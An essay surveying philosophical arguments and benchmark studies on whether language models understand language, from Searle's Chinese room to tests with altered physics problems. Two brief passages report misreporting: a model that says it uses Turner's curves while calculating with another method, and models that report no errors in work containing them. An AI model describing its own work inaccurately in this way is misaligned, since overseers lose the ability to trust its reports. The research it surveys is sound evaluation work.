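1. A computer program consists of operations on symbols that it identifies only by their shapes.
2. A person could carry out any such program by hand and give the same answers as the computer.
3. The person would not come to understand Chinese by doing this.
4. As far as Chinese is concerned, a computer running the program has nothing that the person lacks.

If all four are true, running a program is never enough for understanding. In Searle's terms, the symbols have syntax (rules for arranging them) but no semantics (what they stand for).

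Searle's argument applies to every program, even one that simulates each nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, while Block's applies only to one crude way of producing sensible replies, the lookup table. Searle also thought that an adding machine understands nothing, and that people say it knows how to add because they extend their own purposes to their tools. He still believed that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine that does. He held that brains produce understanding through their physical and chemical powers, and that something made of other materials might have equivalent powers. He could not say what those powers were, which makes it hard to tell what else has them.

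The second premise is true only in principle. Suppose a network has 100 billion adjustable numbers and uses each in one multiplication to choose the next piece of text. A person who did one multiplication a second without a break would need more than 3,000 years to choose that piece. This does not refute Searle, but it weakens his third premise a little, because readers are trusting their reaction to an imagined man with a rulebook.

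### Replies about systems and robots

When Searle tried the example on researchers in artificial intelligence, some at Berkeley replied that the whole system understands Chinese. The man is only part of that system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols. This reply accepts the third premise and rejects the fourth, because on this view the computer corresponds to the whole room and not to the man.

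Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that nothing in him would understand it. This conclusion does not follow. A man who has swallowed a working watch contains something that keeps time, although he cannot tell the time by it. The stroke patient ATH said "fourteen" for 8 + 5 while her finger traced 13, which suggests that a person can have an answer in a form she cannot use in speech.

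Searle also answered that the two supposed systems in the man are not remotely alike. He said the one that handles English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the one that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this contrast restates his view that the Chinese system does not understand, so he seems to have assumed what he needed to prove, as he accused his opponents of doing.

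Researchers at Yale proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols would have causal links with real hamburgers. Searle pointed out that they were conceding much of his case, since the proposal implies that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot, doing the computer's work. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's limbs, but he does not know this and still understands nothing. But no nerve cell in a person's brain knows where its signals come from either, and the person can still see a hamburger. The man's failure to understand is therefore weak evidence about whether the robot understands.

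Others objected that people can tell only from behaviour that someone else understands Chinese, so they should judge a computer the same way. Searle replied that he was asking what people attribute to someone when they say that person understands, not how they know it. The Chinese room therefore gives an examiner little practical help. The man in the room answers everything correctly, so the example suggests no question that would expose him.

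### The octopus under the sea

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) made the more testable claim that a system trained only on the form of language would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". By form they meant whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a computer.

Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, which is what someone can use the expression to get across or bring about. Understanding e means working out i from it. These intents concern things outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open, or more abstract things, such as bank accounts or computer files. A model's training data contain only the expressions, so they concluded that the model cannot learn how expressions pair up with intents.

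They illustrated this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus, posing as B, can handle small talk with A. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said this in response to similar messages. The reply satisfies A only because A gives it a meaning. Later, an angry bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here. They gave a similar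 plea to GPT-2, a language model released by OpenAI in 2019, and it continued with "You're not going to get away with this!"

Later models give far more sensible advice about bears. The octopus had overheard only two people chatting, whereas a large model's training text includes a great deal of what people have written about bears, sticks and weapons. That text is also more than form in the sense the argument needs, because the people who wrote it chose their words to fit their intents and the world. Bender and Koller accepted that whatever the octopus learned would reflect A's and B's intents, but they denied that reproducing the pattern amounts to communicating. If a model gave good advice in every emergency anyone could devise, their claim that it would fail a test would be wrong, and they would be left with something close to Searle's claim that it could pass and still not understand.

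### Why arithmetic is a poor example for Bender and Koller

In an appendix, Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and let it continue five times. They concluded from the results that GPT-2 could not solve the problem, and argued that no model trained only on text could, because a sum has to be interpreted in the world of arithmetic, which is outside language.

This prediction was wrong, as networks trained only to continue strings of symbols have since learned to add whole numbers. Arithmetic was a poor example, because text reveals more about numbers than about almost anything else. Suppose that a castaway who can count overhears thousands of correct calculations in an unknown language, all with positive whole numbers, and guesses which words mean "plus" and "times". The castaway can identify the word for one because multiplying by one leaves every number unchanged.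 Two is then one plus one, three is two plus one, and so on, until the calculations alone have settled which word stands for which number. By contrast, the octopus may notice that "coconut" and "mango" turn up in similar sentences, but this will not help it choose the coconut when someone shows it both fruits.

Bender and Koller could reply that the castaway already knew how to count. A system that had never counted anything might learn the whole pattern of sums and still, like the formalists' pupil, have no idea what sums are for. Wittgenstein made much the same point when he said that mathematical signs must also have a use outside mathematics.

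But text contains things to count as well as words for numbers. A list introduced as five reasons usually contains five, and a sonnet has fourteen lines. A model that learned to match number words with the items on a page would be using numbers to count, at least for the kind of thing it encounters. This is harder because the model receives text in pieces that often don't match words or letters. Still, the gap between knowing the word and knowing what it is about is narrower for "fourteen" than for most words.

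The gap between what a person understands and what a system trained only on text could understand is much wider for words about sensations. Mitchell and Krakauer describe the argument that people know what a tickle is because they have bodies, and that understanding the word means connecting it with a feeling, not with another word. This seems right about part of the meaning. But someone who has never had a migraine can understand a good deal of what a doctor says about migraines, so a person can understand part of what a sensation word means without having had the sensation.

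### Whether predicting words is all that a model does

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued that people misdescribe what they ask a language model to do. He imagined Alice asking her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it is Burundi, and Alice then gets the same answer from a program built around a language model. Bob knows that Alice is asking, has some idea of what she wants to know, and could check his answer on a map or argue about it with someone else. The model inside the program only calculates which words are likely to come next.

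Shanahan distinguished knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He illustrated the difference with a nursery rhyme. Someone can know that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but cannot know that twinkle twinkle little, because those words do not state a fact.

The example shows that these are two different things to know, but not whether a model that has learned the first has also learned the second. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that because engineers trained a model to predict text, it does only that and cannot also reason. They say this inference overlooks the later stages of training, which optimise the model for other things. They also say it treats the goal of the training as a complete description of the result, whereas a girl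 who studied geography only to pass an examination may still have learned where Burundi is.

Shanahan had considered a similar reply. He accepted that training might produce unexpected internal mechanisms and that a model can contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but he pointed out that people who say Wikipedia knows where Burundi is don't mean it literally. He thought that the later training, in which people rate a model's answers, only skews the model slightly towards words that raters would approve of.

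His stronger argument is that a belief about the world has to be open to correction by the world. A model on its own has no access to anything it could check its words against, so he concluded that its mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth. Pointing out the redescription fallacy does not refute this argument, but the conclusion is too strong. When a textbook gives the correct answer to a sum, a mechanism that works out the sum will predict that answer better than one that does not. Training can therefore favour sensitivity to truth wherever the writers of the training text were sensitive to it, although the model has no independent way to discover their mistakes. Nobody can tell from a description of training alone whether a particular model has such a mechanism, because that is a question about the trained network.

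### How a model's words might have meaning

Bender and Koller tied meaning to speakers' intentions. Millière and Buckner survey three other theories that connect words with the world in different ways and could apply to language models.

Kripke and another American philosopher, Hilary Putnam, argued that a name refers to something because of the history of its use. Someone gives a thing a name, and the name passes from speaker to speaker. Later speakers may know almost nothing about the thing and still refer to it. A child who has heard of Burundi once and thinks it is an island is still talking about Burundi, but is mistaken about it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), according to Millière and Buckner, argue that a model's words can refer in the same way, provided the model counts as part of the community whose words it has learned.

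Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner describe two responses to this problem. Koch (2025) holds that a model's design takes the place of this intention, because engineers build the model to continue past patterns of use. Pepp (2025) drops the requirement and allows mechanical repetition to pass reference on. But if repetition is enough, a parrot that has learned to say "Burundi" also refers to Burundi. This theory may well show that a model's words refer to things, but it requires so little of the speaker that it doesn't settle whether the model understands them. It also suits countries better than numbers, since nobody can point to the number fifty-four to name it.

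Lederman and Mahowald (2024) start from an even more modest view, which they call bibliotechnism. On this view, language models are a cultural technology whose outputs get their meaning only from the human text used in training. A photocopy of a letter is meaningful in this derivative way, although the photocopier understands nothing. Searle could accept this view, since he held that any meaning a computer's symbols have is in the minds of its programmers and users.

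Lederman and Mahowald themselves found a problem with the view that a model resembles a photocopier, whose words get their meaning from earlier text. Models seem able to introduce new names, for example for the parts of a picture they have just composed from typed characters, and no earlier text can have fixed what those names refer to. Lederman and Mahowald answer that a model has beliefs and intentions if the most workable explanation of its behaviour attributes them to it, and that it can therefore intend a new name to stand for a new thing. This explains the new names but loses what made the view attractive, because the model is now a speaker with intentions of its own.

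Piantadosi and Hill (2022) consider reference less important. They note that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither clearly refers to anything in the world. Like Sellars and Brandom, they think a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. People reveal these roles whenever they write, so a model could learn them from text.

Their examples show that some words can have meaning without a referent, but not that all words can. "Perpetual motion machine" makes sense to people who already know what motion and machines are. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this difficulty in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn it from a Chinese dictionary, because each definition leads only to more Chinese words. Millière and Buckner add that Block, who developed a theory of this kind in 1986, required the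 roles to link sensory input with a person's actions. They think it is unclear whether the correlations a model learns from text amount to such roles or only simulate them.

For "fifty-four", the theory is nearly sufficient. Most of what there is to know about the number is how it relates to other numbers, and a model can learn this from sums. But sums leave out the use of the number to count things, which Russell accused the formalists of forgetting.

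### Whether training for accuracy connects words with the world

A model's words could also be about the world because its internal states represent the world. Many philosophers hold that a representation must carry information about something, and that the system must use that information to guide what it does. A representation must also be able to be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain occurs when a fly passes, and sometimes when a bee does. If the state stood for whatever caused it, it would stand for "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. Philosophers often solve this problem by appealing to the state's function. On this view, the state represents flies if evolution selected it for helping frogs deal with flies, so when a bee triggers it, it misrepresents the bee as a fly.

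Predicting the next piece of text does not obviously give a network's states any function of this kind. It might select a state that tracks whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, but that is a fact about the sentence. Mollo and Millière (2025) argue that later training can supply such a function because it selects states that contribute to accurate answers. A state that helps the model produce the true statement that Burundi is south of Rwanda could then have the function of representing where Burundi is, and it would misrepresent Burundi's location if it led the model to produce "north" instead.

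In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) argues that later training controls a model's output without significantly altering its internal representation. He points out that earlier GPT models handled meaning in similar ways before developers introduced such training. If he is right, the relevant states were mostly in place before the later training began.

This objection is serious but may not be decisive, because selection can preserve things as well as change them. A builder renovating a house may leave an old wall unchanged because it holds up the new roof, and holding up the roof is then the wall's function, whatever it was originally for. Mollo and Millière would need to show that training kept a state because it made answers accurate, and did not just leave it alone. That is hard to show when raters also reward politeness, confidence and agreement with their own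 mistakes.

Arithmetic may again be an exception. Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough by itself in strictly regulated domains such as board games, and the same reasoning could apply to arithmetic. In a book without misprints, only the correct product follows "47 × 86 =", so training that rewards correct predictions also rewards correct arithmetic.

### Images, tools and counting

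Many current systems learn from more than text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sometimes applies the term "large language model" to systems that also process images and commands to other programs. It defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt. Bender and Koller directed their argument only at systems trained solely to predict strings, so it does not cover systems that learn from more than text.

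Training on images does not guarantee that a system's words are connected to the right things. Shanahan pointed out that a system trained on pictures with captions may say "This is a picture of a dog" because it has detected a kennel. Its words would then be connected to the wrong thing in the picture. If Mollo and Millière are right, pictures are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world, because representation depends on whether training has selected the model's states for getting the world right. A model trained only on text could meet this requirement, while a system that learned to detect kennels instead of dogs would fail it even with a million photographs.

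Putting a language model in a robot does not guarantee that the model knows what its words are about. Shanahan discussed SayCan, a system in which a language model helps a robot with everyday tasks such as clearing up a spill. The model scores possible actions, such as finding a sponge, for their usefulness. A separate component uses the robot's sensors to judge which actions are feasible, and the robot attempts the action with the best combined score. The word "sponge" thus helps the robot pick up a real sponge. But the model had learned the word from text alone, and Shanahan thought that the robot's narrow use of language hardly compared with what people do together by talking.

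Feedback makes a larger difference. Shanahan required beliefs to be open to revision in light of evidence, and he granted that talk of belief would be less problematic for a system that checked its statements about an image and learned from its errors. An agent that corrects its programs after error messages does something similar, though only within its own files. Bender and Koller imagined a model that studies a vast amount of Java code but never sees the results of running it. They said the meaning of a program is the way it turns inputs into outputs. An agent that runs its own programs can observe this, and it can find out that it was wrong about a file without anyone telling it.

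Suppose a system with a camera looks round a hall and reports fifty-four chairs. If it changes its answer to fifty-three when someone carries one out, and does the same with cups and coats, it is using numbers to count, a use the formalists overlooked. Searle would still say that it only exchanges symbols for other symbols, but he would say this of any computer program, whatever it had learned from. His objection is therefore not specific to learning from text.

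## How language models answer when the question is changed

A system that understands a question should still answer correctly when the question is changed, just as a system that counts chairs should give a new number when someone removes one. Most benchmarks for language models do not test this, because their questions stay the same. A model that does well on some of the questions will probably do well on similar ones, but its score does not show whether it relied on recall, clues in the wording or real competence.

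### Why a benchmark score is hard to interpret

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of contamination. In the more serious kind, the test questions or near copies of them appear in the training data, so a model can reproduce the answers. In the other, the training data contain many different questions of the same type. In the paper's example, one model has been trained on three school maths problems of a certain style and another on 10,000. The first may have to work out a fourth problem, while the second may complete the 10,001st from a familiar pattern. But it is hard to call this second kind cheating, since pupils prepare for exams in the same way.

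Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for signs that models had memorised MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They showed six models 513 of its questions with the right answer marked and one wrong answer hidden, and asked for the hidden text. Someone who knows the subject can give the right answer but has little reason to know which wrong answers the question-setter chose. On average, the models reproduced the hidden answer word for word 14 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that they had memorised some questions, although a few hidden answers are easy to guess, such as 30 when the other options are 10, 20 and 40.

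Reddy and Karmakar also report that 72.5 per cent of the questions triggered signs of memorisation. This figure is probably much too high, because it includes cases in which a model filled in a single word missing from the question, as fluent readers often can.

A model can also find the answer from a shallow cue. In an example from Nwadike and colleagues, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include a desert, a roadblock and "populated areas". A model can pick the right option by linking "people" with "populated", without considering where Sammy might go.

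Multiple-choice options give a model a cue to the answer. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 670 problems in atmospheric science, each in two forms. In one, the model chose among four answers. In the other, it saw no options and had to write a program to compute the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the right answer 80 per cent of the time but computed a value within 5 per cent of it only half the time.

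Luck explains part of the difference. If a model picks the right option with frequency p, the usual correction for guessing among four options is

(p − ¼) ÷ (1 − ¼)

which lowers GPT-5.5's 80 per cent to about 73. Faulty answer keys explain some more, since 19 of the 67 templates from which the problems came had defective ones. After Ran and colleagues had allowed for both and accepted computed values within 20 per cent, a gap of 12 to 27 points remained, depending on the model. Some responses showed how it arose. The model calculated a wrong value, observed that it was not among the options, and picked the nearest. A pupil who made six nines 53 would get the mark in the same way if the choices were 42, 48, 54 and 63.

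Low scores can also mislead, because they can depend on the form of the answer. Two models that specialise in climate, ClimateGPT-13B and ClimateGPT-70B, solved almost none of Ran and colleagues' own textbook problems when they had to write programs, and in more than half of their failures the program produced no answer. They did better in ordinary prose. GPT-5.5, by contrast, sometimes ran out of space while reasoning in prose on the three longest problems, but solved the same problems with a program. The stroke patient ATH, who wrote numbers she could not say, would also have scored very differently on written and spoken tests.

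Millière and Buckner therefore treat success as evidence of competence and failure as evidence against it, but accept that further evidence can overturn either conclusion. They deny that a language model is literally Block's lookup table, since models have limited storage and produce text that was not in their training data. They take more seriously the suspicion that models succeed on cases similar to the ones they trained on and fail on less similar ones. To test this, an examiner has to make the question less like familiar examples while still testing the same ability.

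### Why a good test for people may be a bad test for models

A teacher who sets twenty questions on fractions uses the answers to judge whether a student could answer thousands of others. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this usually works. People could in theory misunderstand a concept in countless ways, but in practice they misunderstand it in only a few systematic ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

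They state the argument formally. Let X be all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each string the value 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it is not. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A "keystone" is then a minimal set S of strings such that

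if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

In other words, only people who understand the concept get everything in S right.

Suppose everyone who misunderstands the concept "multiple of nine" thinks either that all numbers ending in nine qualify or that all multiples of three do. The question "Is 39 a multiple of nine?" is then a keystone, because both groups will say yes and only people who understand the concept will say no. But a system that has stored the multiples from 9 to 90 and rejects every other number will also say no, and it will wrongly reject 117, which is 13 times 9.

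Mancoridis and colleagues call this a potemkin, after the sham villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in the keystone correctly but still interprets the concept wrongly. They conclude that a keystone is a valid test for models if the set of interpretations models can have, F_l, equals the set people can have, F_h, so that models misunderstand in the same ways as people.

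This condition is slightly stronger than necessary. The test would also work if models had misunderstandings of their own, provided that each led to a wrong answer somewhere in S, but in practice an examiner can rarely check that. Teachers have chosen questions to catch the mistakes they know pupils make, without language models in mind. A question that reveals a difference in understanding between two children may therefore not reveal one between two models.

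### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins by using a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychological biases, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk-cost fallacy. Of the 224 definitions, 94.2 per cent were correct. For each concept a model defined correctly, it then had to judge whether an example fitted the concept, produce an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit.

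In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and acknowledged this when asked.

| Task after a correct definition | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying an example | 0.55 | about 27.5% | 23.5% to 33% |
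| Generating an example | 0.40 | 40% | 23% to 62% |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 40% | 29% to 52% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate in the first row so that 1 stands for chance, since random guessing would get half the examples wrong. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models were wrong a little more than a quarter of the time.

A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling seems to inflate the numbers. Its more important objection is that people, too, can define things they cannot apply. This is clearly right, since most physics students can recite Newton's third law, yet many still think that a truck pushes harder on a car than the car pushes on the truck. If a correct definition doesn't prove understanding even in people, a model that defines a concept and then misuses it is making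 a mistake that people also make.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They simulated a stricter keystone, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly before they credited it with the concept, and found that models that passed were only modestly more likely to succeed on further examples. But they did not give people the same test for comparison. They relied on selected failures that they judged nobody who understood the concept would make. The failed rhyme is a convincing example. It is much less obvious that people who can define a psychological bias would agree on which internet forum posts display it.

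They also tested whether the models' answers were consistent. Each model produced an example or a counterexample of a concept, then had to classify it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, and o3-mini, a model built to reason in writing before it answers, less than 2 per cent. These contradictions violate Russell's condition (b), that an accurate instrument responds alike to stimuli that do not differ in relevant ways. But a consistent model can still be wrong, as DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted itself yet failed 39 per cent of the tasks that required it to produce an example.

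Another of their measures used questions from MMLU. After a model answered one correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them and marked its own answers. Mancoridis and colleagues counted every disagreement between the answer and the mark as a sign of misunderstanding. In their example, Claude correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers, but then marked this answer wrong. That was an error, but an error in marking is weaker evidence that Claude misunderstood cousins than a wrong answer would have been.

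All seven models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a more recent test in which models instead judged definitions that the researchers had deliberately damaged. Every model accepted the same 69 false definitions, 62 of which were only missing a piece of information. One, for example, described a standby component that starts up after a failure, but omitted that the failure has to be in the primary component. A reader might reasonably call such a definition incomplete rather than false, so some of the misses may only reflect a different standard. It is more telling that models sometimes pointed out the defect in their written reasoning but still accepted the definition.

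### Sentences that a model can complete but not use

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, deliberately produced something very close to a pure language habit. They invented 500 facts. In one, a film director called Paxton pitched a film idea to a producer called Helen and an actor called Blake. They wrote each fact in ten ways and trained ten small models to complete the sentences. Because the facts were fictional, the models could not have learned them anywhere else.

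Afterwards the models completed 76 to 87 per cent of the training sentences word for word. Ma and colleagues then gave them unfinished sentences about who had played which part, for example one that described the presentation and ended just before the director's name. The models got only 10 to 24 per cent of these exactly right. Practice on some of these sentences raised the scores on the rest to only 16 to 31 per cent.

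In this example the director's name came near the beginning of the training sentence but at the end of the question. Researchers already knew that models that have learned that A is B often fail to complete "B is", a problem called the reversal curse. People have a mild version of this problem. Most can recite the alphabet but have to think before saying which letter comes before Q. The experiment shows that training a model on sentences can teach it to recite them almost perfectly while giving it very little it can use for anything else. It does not show that the knowledge of leading models is like this, because even the largest of the ten models was small by the standards of 2026.

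### New wording and new numbers

If a model has memorised a question, rewording the question should make it harder to answer. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions in two ways. One version paraphrased the question, and the other referred to its main person or thing indirectly, as one might write "the president who issued the Emancipation Proclamation" for Lincoln. Average accuracy across the six models tested was 61.5 per cent on the original questions, 56.4 per cent on the paraphrased ones and 54.5 per cent on the indirect ones.

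These figures are weak evidence of memorisation. An indirect description adds a step, because the model must first work out whom the question is about. GPT-4o scored nine points higher on the reworded questions than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29 per cent on the originals, barely better than guessing, which looks more like a fault in the procedure than ignorance. The averages are also inconsistent. When Reddy and Karmakar grouped the same results by subject, the average for the originals was 66 per cent instead of 61.5, although the subjects had almost equal numbers of questions. The falls of nearly 15 points for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B are stronger evidence, but each is based on about a hundred questions.

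Ran and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale. They started from 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science and wrote five paraphrases of each. For the 346 problems that allowed it, they also made five versions with new numbers, so that a memorised answer would no longer help. They tested nine models, most of them both with and without written reasoning before the answer, which gave sixteen configurations. No configuration did significantly worse on the paraphrases or the new-number versions than on the originals.

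They also looked for models that gave the original answer after the numbers had changed, as Russell's boy goes on saying "four". At least two models did this on each of 12 problems, which suggests that those problems had leaked into the training data. Leaving out suspect problems hardly affected the results. The study could have missed an advantage from familiarity of less than about two points, but the results don't look like those of a pupil who has learned the answers by heart.

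Changes to a question caused more errors in earlier models. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to school maths problems. The remarks lowered accuracy by more than 60 percentage points in some cases.

### Problems in which the usual method fails

Changing only the numbers in a problem doesn't change the method for solving it, so a model that has learned the method by rote will still succeed. To detect rote learning, Ran and colleagues changed one condition in each of 67 problems so that the standard method gave a wrong answer. They calculated that wrong answer in advance, so they could tell whether a model had used the standard method or failed for some other reason.

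In one original problem, the air is 5 °C warmer for every 100 km to the east, and an east wind blows at 20 metres per second. An east wind comes from the east and brings warmer air, so the temperature rises by 0.001 °C per second. The altered problem has an "eastward" wind, which blows towards the east and brings colder air, so the temperature falls at the same rate. Nine model configurations each answered the altered problem three times, and 8 of the 27 answers still gave a rise in temperature, a mistake that a person in a hurry could easily make too.

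In a harder problem, two balls roll towards each other on a frictionless plane while the Earth's rotation deflects them slightly. The task is to find the speed at which they just miss. The usual solution assumes that they come closest at the halfway point. In the altered version, the balls are so large compared with the distance between them that they would meet before that point. The usual solution then gives a speed a third too high. Of the 27 attempts, 18 gave exactly that speed, and these came from seven of the nine configurations.

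For each configuration, Ran and colleagues worked out how often it failed an altered problem after solving the original.

| Configuration | Originals solved | Altered problems solved | Failures on altered problems whose original it had solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 98% | 96% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 97% | 97% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, with reasoning | 91% | 87% | 6% |
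| GPT-5.5 | 91% | 89% | 7% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, with reasoning | 88% | 82% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 82% | 73% | 21% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 83% | 73% | 21% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, with reasoning | 85% | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 67% | 57% | 36% |

Ran and colleagues conclude that even leading models often fall back on standard solutions when the conditions have changed. That is a harsh summary of a 3 per cent failure rate, although there are reasons to think the true rate is higher. GPT-5.5 itself proposed 62 of the 67 alterations, and Ran and colleagues kept a problem only if a leading model could solve it, which they acknowledge favoured the strongest models. The weakest model's failure rate of 36 per cent may exaggerate the effect of habit. A model that solves only two-thirds of the original problems probably solves some of them by luck, so it would fail some altered problems even if they were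 no harder.

The improvement with reasoning is easier to trust, because it also appears in models that were not used to write the problems. DeepSeek-V4-flash failed 21 per cent of the altered problems without reasoning and 6 per cent with it. The same model can apparently either apply the familiar method or detect that it no longer works, depending on how much it writes before answering.

Ran and colleagues also found cases in which a model described one method and used another. A problem about chimney smoke required a set of published curves known as Turner's. GPT-5.5 stated that it was using them but calculated with a different set. Several published formulas approximate Turner's curves and the marking relied on one of them, so the case is not a clear failure of calculation, and Ran and colleagues left it out of their main statistics. But the model's description of its method was false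 regardless of which formula is best.

### Physics under invented laws

Zhang went further and tested models on imagined worlds with different laws of physics. He gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro everyday descriptions of what an observer in one of these worlds would see. The models had to work out rules that explained the observations, state them precisely, apply them to new situations, and check their own work. Each stage took place in a new conversation that contained only the earlier answers.

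In the first world, an object's speed depends on how hard something is pushing it at that moment. A block moves at full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops as soon as the pull ends. The second follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and smoke rises because its natural place is above. In the third, which Zhang calls Decay World, everything measurable shrinks by 1 per cent a second, including the swing of a pendulum, the heat of a cup and the spin of a top. Each model made five attempts at each world.

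| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed depends on the present push | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Everything shrinks by 1% a second | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

To pass, a model had to meet every requirement, including some that had nothing to do with physics. In the first world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions every time. It failed three attempts only because its lists of rules were repetitive or poorly organised. Zhang also banned the vocabulary of modern physics, and a model broke the ban even if it used a banned word only to say that the idea did not apply. Gemini's failures in the first world are better evidence of habit, because in four of its five attempts it reverted to the ordinary law that a push produces acceleration.

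The results from Decay World are more informative in detail. The models made 60 numerical predictions about it. They always had the direction of the change right, and in 37 cases the amount as well. In the other 23 the amount was wrong, most often because the model had assumed that energy was what shrank by 1 per cent a second. A weight on a spring shows why this matters. If it starts with a swing of 10 cm, then after 100 seconds the rule of Decay World gives

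10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 cm

But in ordinary physics the energy of a spring depends on the square of the swing. If the energy shrank by 1 per cent a second, the swing would shrink by only about half a per cent a second and would still be about 6 cm after 100 seconds.

The score of 0 out of 15 is misleading, because the models got 37 of the 60 individual quantities right. Each attempt required four correct quantities. If each quantity had a 37/60 chance of being right, independently of the others, all four would be right in only about one attempt in seven. Still, the errors have a pattern that chance would not produce. The models could state an unfamiliar rule in words and then calculate with the familiar one. Physics students often make a similar mistake, reverting from the laws they have just learned to the beliefs they held before the course.

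The models were poor at detecting errors. In each world, at least two-thirds of the attempts that contained an error ended with the model reporting none.

### Mathematics without published answers

The tests so far change something familiar. New mathematics offers a different test, because a model cannot have memorised a proof that did not yet exist. Zhang mentions a result that OpenAI announced in May 2026. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points, in a set of a given size in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. One of OpenAI's internal models found a construction that exceeds this limit, and nine outside mathematicians helped check it.

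FrontierMath, run by the research institute Epoch AI, is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems whose answers are not public. When Epoch introduced the hardest set, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and solved the last problem that no AI had managed, as the technology outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, after a review found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems (Epoch AI, 2026, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). But the corrections cannot account for most of the rise.

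Keeping the answers secret makes memorisation unlikely. A model can still answer correctly without a proof, because FrontierMath checks only the final answer. It might find the right number by trying small cases and extending the pattern, which is a real skill but not the one the problem's author meant to test.

Proofs are better evidence in this respect. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released (OpenAI, 2026, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If a proof passes, its conclusion follows, however the model found it. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the one in the manuscript, and that the result is new and worth having. According to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026),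 OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs might contain errors. Mathematicians had had only about a day with the manuscripts when the first reports appeared, so most of the results without formal proofs are not yet established.

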